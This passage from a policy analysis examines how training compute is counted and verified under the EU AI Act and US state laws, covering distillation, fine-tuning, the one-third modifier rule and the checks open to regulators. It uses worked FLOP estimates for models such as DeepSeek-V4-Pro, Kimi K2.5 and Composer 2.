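Under paragraph 23, however, the experts are not separate models. DeepSeek made them after the large pre-training run, so they belong to V4-Pro's lifecycle. Updates to their parameters are arguably updates to "the model", which a provider must count. But the exclusion applies even when teacher and student are the same model, and it probably prevails because it is the more specific rule. The shared pre-training still counts, because the final model uses those weights too. If DeepSeek started the final model from one of the experts, that expert's training would also count.

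The compute used for the distillation itself counts in full. If one teacher scores each token, then generating the token, scoring it and training the student on it take 10 · P FLOP, and 0.61 trillion tokens would close the gap. If ten teachers score each token, the total is 28 · P FLOP per token, and 0.22 trillion tokens would be enough. DeepSeek's description suggests something closer to the first case, since the student learns mainly from whichever expert teacher suits the task.

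For V3.2, V4's predecessor, DeepSeek used a reinforcement learning stage that mixed several domains, and all the updates in such a stage count toward the model's training compute. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation. It gives technical reasons for the change, but the change also moves some of the most compute-intensive post-training into teacher models, whose training a provider can leave out of the reported total.

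### The case for counting the teacher

Distillation makes compute a less accurate measure of capability. If a student comes close to its teacher's abilities with a twentieth of the compute, its own total is a poor indicator of the risks it poses. A developer could also exploit the exclusion by spending most of its compute on a teacher and releasing only a student below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a student as a systemic-risk model, but it would have to find the model and justify the designation itself.

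*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a definition of training compute that would close this gap. It would count every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output. This covers data preparation and, for a distilled model, the training of the teacher. The definition is recursive, so it also includes the training of the teacher's own teacher, and it stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. Discarded training runs don't count.

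Aguirre wants to prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, which helps explain why he defines compute so broadly. If a student model didn't inherit its teacher's compute, a developer could stay under such a cap by training a chain of models, each just below it and each learning from the last. Because his definition refers to a set of computations, it would count pre-training only once when ten expert models and their student share it.

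A rule that counts a teacher's training compute toward the distilled model's total would be hard to apply to ordinary web data. Much of the text online now comes from language models, often with little human editing. On a strict reading, a developer that trains on such text would have to include the training compute of every model that generated some of it.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The student therefore inherited the teacher's legal status but not its compute, and the $5 million minimum excluded small projects.

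At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assume, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A training run that cost about $5.6 million, like DeepSeek-V3's, would have just exceeded the $5 million minimum. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so a start-up that distilled someone else's model would normally have been exempt.

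The clause would not have covered either model above. Behemoth's estimated compute is about half of 10^26 FLOP, so it was not a frontier model. DeepSeek's experts are also below 10^26 FLOP by any plausible count. In addition, the New York State Senate defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, but DeepSeek's experts and their student come from the same base model.

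The clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature when she signed the act in December 2025. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which brought the act closer to California's law. It repealed the original article and replaced it with one that has no distillation clause.

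The definition now in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It counts compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. A student trained from scratch is hard to describe as a modification of its teacher, so New York, like the EU, would probably count only the student's own training.

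### The case for leaving it out

Counting a teacher's compute toward each of its students would attribute the same compute to many models. If a company distilled ten students from a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, all ten would be above the EU threshold, including one small enough to run on a phone. The Act presumes that models above the threshold match the most advanced ones, which would be false for most of these students because students rarely acquire everything their teacher can do.

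Developers often don't know the teacher's compute, because companies with closed models rarely publish it. The AI Office has acknowledged that the compute used to generate data with someone else's model can be hard to calculate. The compute used to train that model is even harder to estimate, and an estimate based on guesses could not reliably fall within the Commission's 30% margin.

Counting the teacher's compute toward a distilled model would mostly burden small developers. Universities, start-ups and hobbyists regularly fine-tune small models on text from much larger ones. A project costing a few hundred dollars could then subject its developer to the duties that apply to systemic-risk models.

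These are good reasons not to count every teacher, but they are much weaker when the provider trained the teacher itself. That provider knows how much compute the teacher used, and a company that can train a model above 10^25 FLOP is not small. Very small students would still be a problem, but a minimum like New York's would solve it. The Commission could therefore exclude only teachers that the provider neither trained nor commissioned, and set a minimum for the student's own compute. Maverick might then be presumed to pose systemic risk, depending on the minimum, while a student fine-tuned on a closed model's answers would not.

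### Distillation from closed models

The exclusion also covers teachers that a developer accesses only through an interface, with or without the owner's permission. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the Chinese company MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for unauthorised distillation. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee.

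DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation in 2025, during peer review of its R1 paper, by denying that R1 had learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on web pages, which would have included some machine-written text. If R1 learned from other models' output only through those pages, the Commission would not count any of the compute used to generate that text, because the data was public.

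Even if Anthropic's allegations are entirely true, they make little difference to the EU total. Suppose each exchange contained 10,000 tokens and the teacher had 500 billion active parameters, a guess, since Anthropic doesn't publish the number. Generating all the text would take:

2 × (500 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^6 × 10^4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than 2% of the threshold, divided among three companies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would still be below the threshold even if DeepSeek had collected all of it.

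Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total could put all of the resulting models over the threshold, but such a rule would be almost impossible to enforce. The student's developer would have to admit to the distillation, and the teacher's owner would have to disclose the teacher's training compute. A developer that denied the distillation would report only its own training, and the student's published size and token count would be the same whether or not it was distilled.

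## Fine-tuning and continued training of an existing open model

Many developers start from the weights of an existing open model instead of training one from scratch. If the original provider keeps training its model, the EU counts all the compute it uses on the model toward one total. Anyone else who trains the model further (a downstream modifier) becomes a provider only if the modification is large, which normally means using more than a third of the original model's training compute.

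### When the original provider keeps training

Under the lifecycle rule, everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run counts as part of the same model, so further training adds to the model's total compute. For example, according to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI took a checkpoint from near the end of Kimi K2's pre-training and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, then on 700 billion tokens with longer contexts. K2 and K2.5 both have 32 billion active parameters.

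| Stage | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| K2 pre-training | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| K2.5 joint pre-training | 15T | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| K2.5 long-context training | 0.7T | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Total | 31.2T | 6.0 × 10^24 |

The total leaves out post-training, for which the report gives no compute figures, and the separate training of K2.5's image encoder. The encoder's training used about a trillion tokens, but Moonshot ran them through a much smaller language model, so it probably took only around 10^22 FLOP.

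Moonshot can use about 4.0 × 10^24 more FLOP before reaching the threshold, enough to train on 21 trillion more tokens. Another round the size of K2.5's joint pre-training would bring the family's total to 8.9 × 10^24. A second would bring it to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, although each round would have used less than a third of the threshold amount.

The total is less clear when versions branch. K2.5 starts from a pre-training checkpoint, so its weights include none of Moonshot's later post-training of K2. Under a literal reading of the lifecycle rule, that post-training still counts, because K2 and K2.5 are the same model. Under the Commission's general rule, which counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, it would count only where K2 generated training data for K2.5. The guidelines also leave open whether a later version that crosses the threshold changes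 the status of earlier versions that people can still download.

Kimi K3's training compute total almost certainly starts from zero rather than adding to K2's. K3 has 104 billion active parameters and, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), combines two types of attention in 93 layers. This architecture is too different from K2's for Moonshot to have simply continued training K2's weights.

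The European Commission also lets a model released before 2 August 2025 keep its August 2027 deadline throughout its lifecycle, including after continued training. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, so K2.5, released in 2026, appears to have until August 2027 too.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

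The rule covers only modifiers that are independent of the original provider, since work done on the provider's behalf counts as part of the original model's lifecycle. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface, it can be unclear who is modifying it. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

For DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the sum is:

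(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

(1.1 × 10^24) ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 5 × 10^12 tokens

Continued training of DeepSeek's model would reach the Commission's criterion at about 4.9 trillion tokens, a third of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used, because each further token takes the same compute as an original one. A third of DeepSeek's reported chip-hours would cost about $1.9 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumes. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

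| Original model | One-third line (FLOP) | Further tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.9T |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 10.4T |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.2 × 10^24 | 11T |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.2T |

The token counts assume that the modifier updates all the weights, but some modifiers freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on. This skips most of one of the three matrix multiplications, so each token takes about 4 · P operations instead of 6 · P. A modifier of DeepSeek-V3 would then reach the threshold at about 7.4 trillion tokens.

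The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. With a fixed threshold, someone modifying a small model could use far more data than someone modifying a large one before becoming a provider.

Unless the model is a systemic-risk model, "training compute" here covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Generating synthetic data does not count on either side of the comparison, and generating rollouts for reinforcement learning probably doesn't either. A modifier that relies on reinforcement learning may therefore be further below the threshold than one would estimate from its chip-hours.

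A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it used. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

### When the original's compute is unknown

A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate how much compute the original took. In that case, the Commission replaces the line with a third of the threshold for the original's category:

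- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose model

Both fallbacks in effect assume that the original model's training compute is at the bottom of its category. This assumption makes a large difference for ordinary models, whose training compute can be anywhere from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. The lower fallback is about 33 times below the DeepSeek-V3 line. If DeepSeek had not published its token count and nobody could estimate it, a modifier would become a provider after training on about 150 billion tokens instead of 4.9 trillion.

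An original developer that does not report its training compute can therefore burden those who build on its model. The developer itself loses little, because providers of exempt open models do not have to give downstream companies any documentation.

For a modifier who cannot find or estimate Kimi K3's training token count, the fallback threshold is 5.3 trillion further tokens if K3 is a systemic-risk model, but only 53 billion if it is not. Without the token count, the modifier may not know which threshold applies.

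The guidelines refer modifiers to the same annex that providers use, and its 30% margin is hard to meet without a token count. A modifier may still be able to show that the original model took at least a certain amount of compute, which is all it needs if its modification is small. The guidelines don't specify whether such a lower bound is enough to avoid the fallback.

### Thomson

The information company Thomson Reuters, working with Imperial College London, has published a compute total for a modified open model. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how they trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B further for legal, tax and journalistic work. The original has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. They used the Commission's hardware method, with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for each Nvidia B200 chip:

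| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Preference training, two stages | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Judge models that score the attempts | 32 | 8.4 | 35% and 56% | 2.6 × 10^22 |
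| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The developers put the cost of the whole run at under $450,000.

Chen and colleagues compare their total only with 10^25 FLOP and conclude that Thomson is outside the systemic-risk category. They are very likely right, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the weights they started from. It also doesn't show whether Thomson Reuters has become a provider, which depends on the one-third rule.

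Thomson's further training would exceed a third of the original model's compute only if Alibaba had trained Qwen3.5-397B on fewer than 13.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba said it used considerably more data than for the previous generation, Qwen3, according to The Decoder. The Commission's worked examples include two unnamed language models trained on 36 trillion tokens, and their sizes match Qwen3 models. If Qwen3.5-397B was also trained on 36 trillion tokens, it took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Thomson's further training would then add 13%, for a cumulative total of 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

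If the Commission did not accept such an estimate, the fallback would apply, and Thomson Reuters's total would be 14 times too high. The modification would then make the company a provider only because Alibaba's token count was missing.

The reported total is probably much too high, however. Chen and colleagues give a budget of 200 billion tokens for continued pre-training:

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) ≈ 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP

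This is a twelfth of their hardware figure for that stage. It implies the chips averaged about 7% of peak speed, not 85%. The paper names the architecture method as a cross-check but gives no result from it.

An 85% utilisation rate would be about twice what Meta and DeepSeek report for their training runs. It may be the share of time the chips were busy rather than the share of their peak arithmetic speed they achieved. The Commission's term, "GPU utilisation", makes the two easy to confuse.

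If every stage ran at 7% of peak, Thomson's total would be about 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is far below a third of the original model's likely compute, but about 1.5 times the fallback threshold. The narrower count probably allows leaving out the judge models and the rollouts, which might bring the total below the fallback threshold too.

The smaller version, Thomson-1.0-Small, took less compute but is closer to its one-third threshold. Chen and colleagues report 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP for it and name Qwen3.6-35B as its base. If Qwen3.6-35B has 3 billion active parameters, like an earlier Qwen model of similar size, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the modification used about 25% as much compute as the original training.

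### Composer 2

Cursor, an American coding-tool company, modified an open model on a much larger scale. It did not name the base model when it launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the base is Kimi K2.5, as does a Moonshot post that Willison (2026) reproduces.

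The evidence on compute is weaker. The technical report describes continued pre-training followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, but gives no total for operations, tokens or chip-hours. The only figure comes from a social media post by Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, who said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute. *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (techbird365, 2026) quotes the post.

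The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) paraphrases Robinson's statement as a quarter of the pre-training. Robinson's own wording is more reliable, because the paraphrase would mean Cursor had continued pre-training on over 90 trillion tokens, which is implausible.

The one-third test needs only the ratio. If a quarter of the compute came from the base, Cursor added three times the original's compute, which is nine times the line. The cumulative total also needs the figure for K2.5:

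(6.0 × 10^24) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Cursor's share would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold even without counting the compute used to train the inherited weights. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is very likely the provider of a systemic-risk model, although K2.5 is below the threshold based on its pre-training figures.

Composer 2 launched 45 days after the date on the K2.5 report. Performing 1.8 × 10^25 operations in that time would take about 5,000 B200 chips running at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. That is possible but a large commitment. Robinson may have been comparing costs or chip-hours instead of operations.

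The conclusions can hold even if his figure is far off. The total compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP if Cursor contributed more than 40% of it, and Cursor exceeds the one-third threshold if it contributed more than 25%.

Cursor did more of its own training for Composer 2.5 in May 2026. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor started from the same K2.5 checkpoint and that its own training accounted for 85% of the total compute. That implies a total of about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B.

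### Crossing 10^25 with inherited weights

Cursor's own training is probably enough to cross the threshold. Other modifiers might cross it only when the original model's training compute is included. For example, a modifier that added 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to K2.5 would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP but would have performed less than half of it.

When a developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to train them counts toward the new model's cumulative total, even if someone else trained them. The guidelines therefore suggest that this modifier must notify the Commission. The modification also used 75% as much compute as the original model, so the modifier is a provider.

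The 10^25 FLOP threshold for notification applies to any provider whose model meets it, including one that modified an existing model. The guidelines discuss modifiers' systemic-risk duties only where the original is already a systemic-risk model, but they list the threshold as a separate reason to notify.

The rules leave a gap when the original model is already close to the threshold. A modifier becomes a provider when it adds more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier can take it past 10^25 with a smaller addition and not become a provider. Crossing from any lower starting point requires adding more than a third.

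DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in this range, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula. Training it on 2 trillion more tokens would bring the total above 10^25 FLOP, but this is far below the one-third line of 11 trillion tokens, so the modifier would normally not be a provider. DeepSeek would not have to count training that another company did independently, so nobody would have to notify the Commission about the modified model.

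### Chains of modifiers

Successive modifications by different companies could have the same effect from a much lower starting point. Suppose one company trains DeepSeek-V3 further and releases the result, another continues from there, and so on. The guidelines don't specify whether "the original model" is then DeepSeek's version or the one each company received.

Successive companies can take DeepSeek's model from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to just over the 10^25 threshold without any of them becoming a provider, if each adds slightly less than a third of the training compute. This takes four companies if each calculates the third from the model it received, and seven if each calculates it from DeepSeek's original.

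The Commission could close this gap by adding up the compute used in all modifications since the last version that had a provider. The company that pushed the sum past a third would then become the provider. But this calculation would require compute figures from every earlier modifier, none of whom has a duty to publish them.

A single company could also split its training into several releases, each below the one-third threshold. The lifecycle rule adds up the compute of a provider's successive versions, but a modifier below the threshold is not yet a provider. The better reading is still to add the company's training rounds together, since treating them as separate small modifications would make little sense, but the guidelines don't state this.

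### California's rule

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the revoked federal order did not specify whether fine-tuning compute counted toward 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 explicitly counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer" applies to an earlier foundation model.

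For a company that keeps training its own model, this wording works much like the EU's lifecycle rule. For anyone else, it is ambiguous. If "the original training run" includes a run by another company, even a brief fine-tune of a model above 10^26 operations produces another model above the threshold, which the modifier has arguably trained. If only the developer's own compute counts, a modifier would have to perform more than 10^26 operations itself to cross the threshold.

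SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule to exclude small modifications, although its revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The law also requires a transparency report before a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but it doesn't define "substantially" by an amount of compute.

None of this affects the models above yet. Even with all of Moonshot's compute included, Composer 2.5 totals about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40% of California's threshold.

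## Checking a compute figure that only the developer knows

Regulators depend on developers' figures almost as much as outsiders do. Under the AI Act, the provider estimates its own training compute, chooses the method, and decides from the result whether it has anything to report. Outsiders can check parts of the estimate, and for an open model they can check the parameter count exactly. But they can't see how many tokens the model processed in training, and that number often determines how a model near 10^25 FLOP is classified.

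### What the provider reports

A provider whose estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission. The Commission wants the notification to give the estimate to two significant figures (its example is 2.3 × 10^25) and explain how the provider reached it, including any approximations. It does not list logs, invoices or token counts among what the provider should send.

The figure may be a forecast, because the Commission expects providers to estimate compute before the large pre-training run begins. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. They add that the Commission needs to clarify how certain a provider must be that it will cross the threshold.

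Two significant figures suggest more precision than the Commission's 30% margin requires, so the second digit means little.

Notification also tells the Commission only about models above the threshold. A provider whose estimate comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP sends nothing.

### Why an open model's compute may go unrecorded

The developer of a closed model below the threshold should still have the figure on file. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the technical documentation to include the training time and the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations. The AI Office can ask for this documentation at any time.

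The provider of an exempt open model doesn't have to record the model's training compute, even though the model qualifies for the exemption partly because that compute is below 10^25 FLOP. If the provider's estimate is wrong, there may be no document in which anyone could find the mistake.

The Commission's guidelines ask providers to document their assumptions, but they are not binding and don't specify a format for the record or how long to keep it. Open providers must still publish a summary of their training data, and an exact token count in that summary would supply the term missing from the compute formula. Many developers have so far published only cursory information about their data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

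The Commission can also ask for the figure directly, since the European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request the documentation a provider has drawn up or "any additional information" needed to assess compliance. An exempt provider therefore can't refuse to give a compute figure on the ground that it never had to record one, although it can't hand over logs it has deleted. An exempt provider based outside the EU also doesn't need a representative there, so the Commission may have nobody in the EU to contact.

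A modest remedy would be to ask open providers with compute estimates above, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP to keep a one-page record. It would list the active parameters, tokens and chip-hours for each stage, and any synthetic data the provider generated. Developers need most of these numbers to plan and pay for a training run, so the extra work would be small.

### What the weights reveal

The strongest check requires no trust in the developer. Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters. The configuration file released with the weights gives the number of experts and how many of them process each token. Software needs these settings to run the model properly, so users would soon notice a false value. An analyst can also use the file to calculate how much compute attention requires, as in the calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro above.

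An analyst cannot read the number of training tokens from a model's weights. Training changes the values of the parameters but not how many there are, so the file is the same size after 30 trillion tokens as after one trillion. An analyst could estimate the amount of training from how well the model predicts new text, but cleaner data or a better teacher model can also improve prediction.

Anyone can count a model's parameters from its open weights, so the number of training tokens is the only unknown in an estimate of pre-training compute. For V4-Pro, only DeepSeek knows that number, and an error of about 3% in it would be enough to change whether the estimate crosses the regulatory threshold. The weights provide even less evidence of the compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer later discarded, or to run a teacher model during distillation.

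### Whether the reported numbers agree

If a developer publishes both the token count and the chip-hours, the two together must imply a believable chip speed. Erben and colleagues list this kind of agreement between methods as a possible way to verify training runs. It can expose large mistakes such as the Thomson figure, for which the developers used a utilisation of 85% although the reported tokens implied about 7%.

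Smaller discrepancies are harder to spot. Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, that requires 8.4 million chip-hours. The developer could misreport it in two ways:

| What the developer reports | Tokens | Chip-hours | Compute (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 50T | 8.4 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% |
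| Too few tokens | 40T | 8.4 million | 9.6 × 10^24 | 32% |
| Too few tokens and too few hours | 40T | 6.7 million | 9.6 × 10^24 | 40% |

Both false reports put the model below the threshold. The first implies a utilisation of 32%, which would not raise suspicion because it is close to the rates implied for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The second leaves no discrepancy.

Agreement between a developer's published numbers is good evidence against an accidental error but weak evidence against a deliberate understatement. A false report is harder to construct when it gives more detail, because the details have to be consistent. The batch size multiplied by the number of training steps has to match the token count, the number of chips multiplied by the training time has to match the chip-hours, and the run has to fit between the chips' arrival and the model's release. A developer that changes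 one of these numbers has to change others to match, and some of its engineers will know the real ones. But an exempt developer has no duty to publish any of them, and if it publishes only a token count, outsiders have nothing to compare it with.

### What the hardware allows

Chips can't run faster than their peak speed, so a limit on chip-hours is also a limit on compute. For the H100, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes:

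| Average speed | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 8-bit peak | 1.4 million |
| 16-bit peak | 2.8 million |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 7.0 million |

Real runs stay well below both the 16-bit and 8-bit peaks. A developer that used fewer than 1.4 million H100 hours can't have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold with those chips. Above that, whether it did depends on the precision and efficiency of the run. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's reported hours rule out 10^25 FLOP at the 16-bit peak but would allow 1.5 × 10^25 at the 8-bit peak. The model is still below the threshold at any realistic utilisation.

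A check based on chip-hours is independent only if the chip-hours figure comes from someone other than the developer. An outsider who has confirmed the number of chips in a company's cluster still needs to know how long they were used to train the model. For example, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 would take 57 days to perform 10^25 operations at their 16-bit peak, and almost five months at the utilisation DeepSeek measured.

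Training cost gives a rougher estimate of compute than chips do. Epoch AI used the training cost of Mistral Large, an earlier Mistral model, and a cloud company's rental prices to estimate the model's compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. It labels this estimate low-precision. For Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had only the company's comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", so its estimate ranged from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

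### Estimates from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither token counts nor chip-hours, an outsider can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects scores for models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It uses each curve to estimate the unknown model's compute, then takes the median. Because newer models get more from the same compute, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

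To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data, estimated their compute from the rest, and compared the results with the true figures. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The examples it gives include these:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
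| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |

The estimate for Qwen2.5-72B is on the wrong side of the EU threshold. The same thing happened when Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family at once. One model in that family, evidently the 70B, was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but its true total was 6.3 × 10^24.

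An error this large makes the method unusable for any model near the threshold. If an estimate of exactly 10^25 FLOP may be off by a factor of five in either direction, the true total could be anywhere from 2 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25. Even the average error far exceeds the 30% that the Commission allows a provider.

The method works even less well for the open models of 2026 than the test suggests. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models, which spend extra compute when answering and so may score higher than their training compute would predict. Epoch AI also notes that progress in algorithms makes the estimates for newer models too high. Sparse designs probably have the same effect, since they get more capability from each training operation. The largest error in the table is for DeepSeek-V2, which has a sparse mixture-of-experts design.

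An outsider's judgement can move a model to the threshold, as happened with the closed model Inflection-2.5. Its developer said training took 40% of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead listed Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because it outperformed the developer's previous model, which had used that much. The reasoning is sensible, but better data or algorithms could also explain the improvement.

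### Records held by cloud companies

Apart from the weights, the cloud company's record of chip use is the evidence that depends least on the developer's word. Heim and Koessler had such records in mind for outside verification.

However, these records give chip-hours, and the cloud company may not measure the utilisation needed to convert them to operations. A bill also doesn't separate training from serving users or from failed experiments, and a developer can divide its work among several cloud companies. Even so, a bill for 3 million H100 hours would be hard to reconcile with a claim of 8 million, or the other way round. Developers that own their data centres have no such outside record.

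Under Article 91, the Commission can request information only from the model's provider, not from the provider's cloud company. The Commission could ask the provider for its cloud invoices, which would be harder to falsify than a number in a report, but it would have to trust the provider to hand over all of them.

Erben and colleagues also consider the harder problem of undeclared training runs, which have no reported figure to check. One possible method they discuss is monitoring large computing clusters. This would show an authority where large runs could be taking place even if no developer had reported one, but it would require cooperation from the countries where the clusters are.

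### Proving how a model was trained

A more ambitious approach is for the developer to prove its training history. During the run, it would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data order and the random settings. It would also give a third party a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, so that the developer could not make up the history later. An inspector would then choose some of the intervals, repeat the training from one saved copy, and check whether this produced the next saved copy.

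Repeating a small part of a training run is cheap. A thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take about 2,700 chip-hours and cost about $5,300 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes.

Repeating intervals of a training run to check the developer's figure is difficult in practice. The inspector needs the training data, which most developers keep secret. Large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order, so a repeated interval may match the original only approximately. A developer could also hide all its extra training in one interval. If the inspector chose ten of a thousand intervals at random, the chance of finding the false one would be 1%. Choosing the intervals where the weights changed most should improve the odds. Synthetic data generation would need a separate record, because it doesn't update the weights.

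Projects that publish their training logs, such as K2-Horizon and Marin, come closest to having independently verifiable compute figures, because outsiders can check much more than a final token count. Both are far below 10^25 FLOP, so correcting an error in their figures would be unlikely to move them across that threshold.

The Commission's guidelines require no saved copies, fingerprints or cloud records. Whistleblower protection has advanced most visibly of the methods in Erben and colleagues' October 2025 study. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure reporting tool for people who work with model providers. An engineer who knows the real token count could use it.

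### What the Commission can demand

The information request is the most important power for checking compute among the enforcement powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. The Commission must state in the request what the provider has to supply, the deadline, and the fines for a false answer. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send one.

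Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaching the Act or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A wrong estimate made in good faith is therefore not automatically punishable, but it can be if the provider was careless. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, about twice Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

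*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or refuse access. Article 101 has no lower tier, so the higher figures apply.

If the provider's answers are not enough, an evaluation can follow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the European Commission may demand, including source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and anything the provider's own employees can see. An open model's weights are already public, and tests of the finished model measure its capabilities rather than its training compute. Employee-level access is more useful because it could include training logs, if the provider still has them.

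The same regulation gives the Commission five years from the end of an offence to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the period, up to ten years in total. A provider might therefore have to defend a 2026 estimate in the 2030s, so it has good reason to keep the records even if it is exempt from writing the documentation.

The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to Fortune (2026). Forkast reports that its powers include physical inspections of providers' premises, which would be the most direct way to count chips. But neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation mentions them, and Article 101 sets no fine for refusing one, so it is unclear how far that power extends to model providers.

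### The first requests

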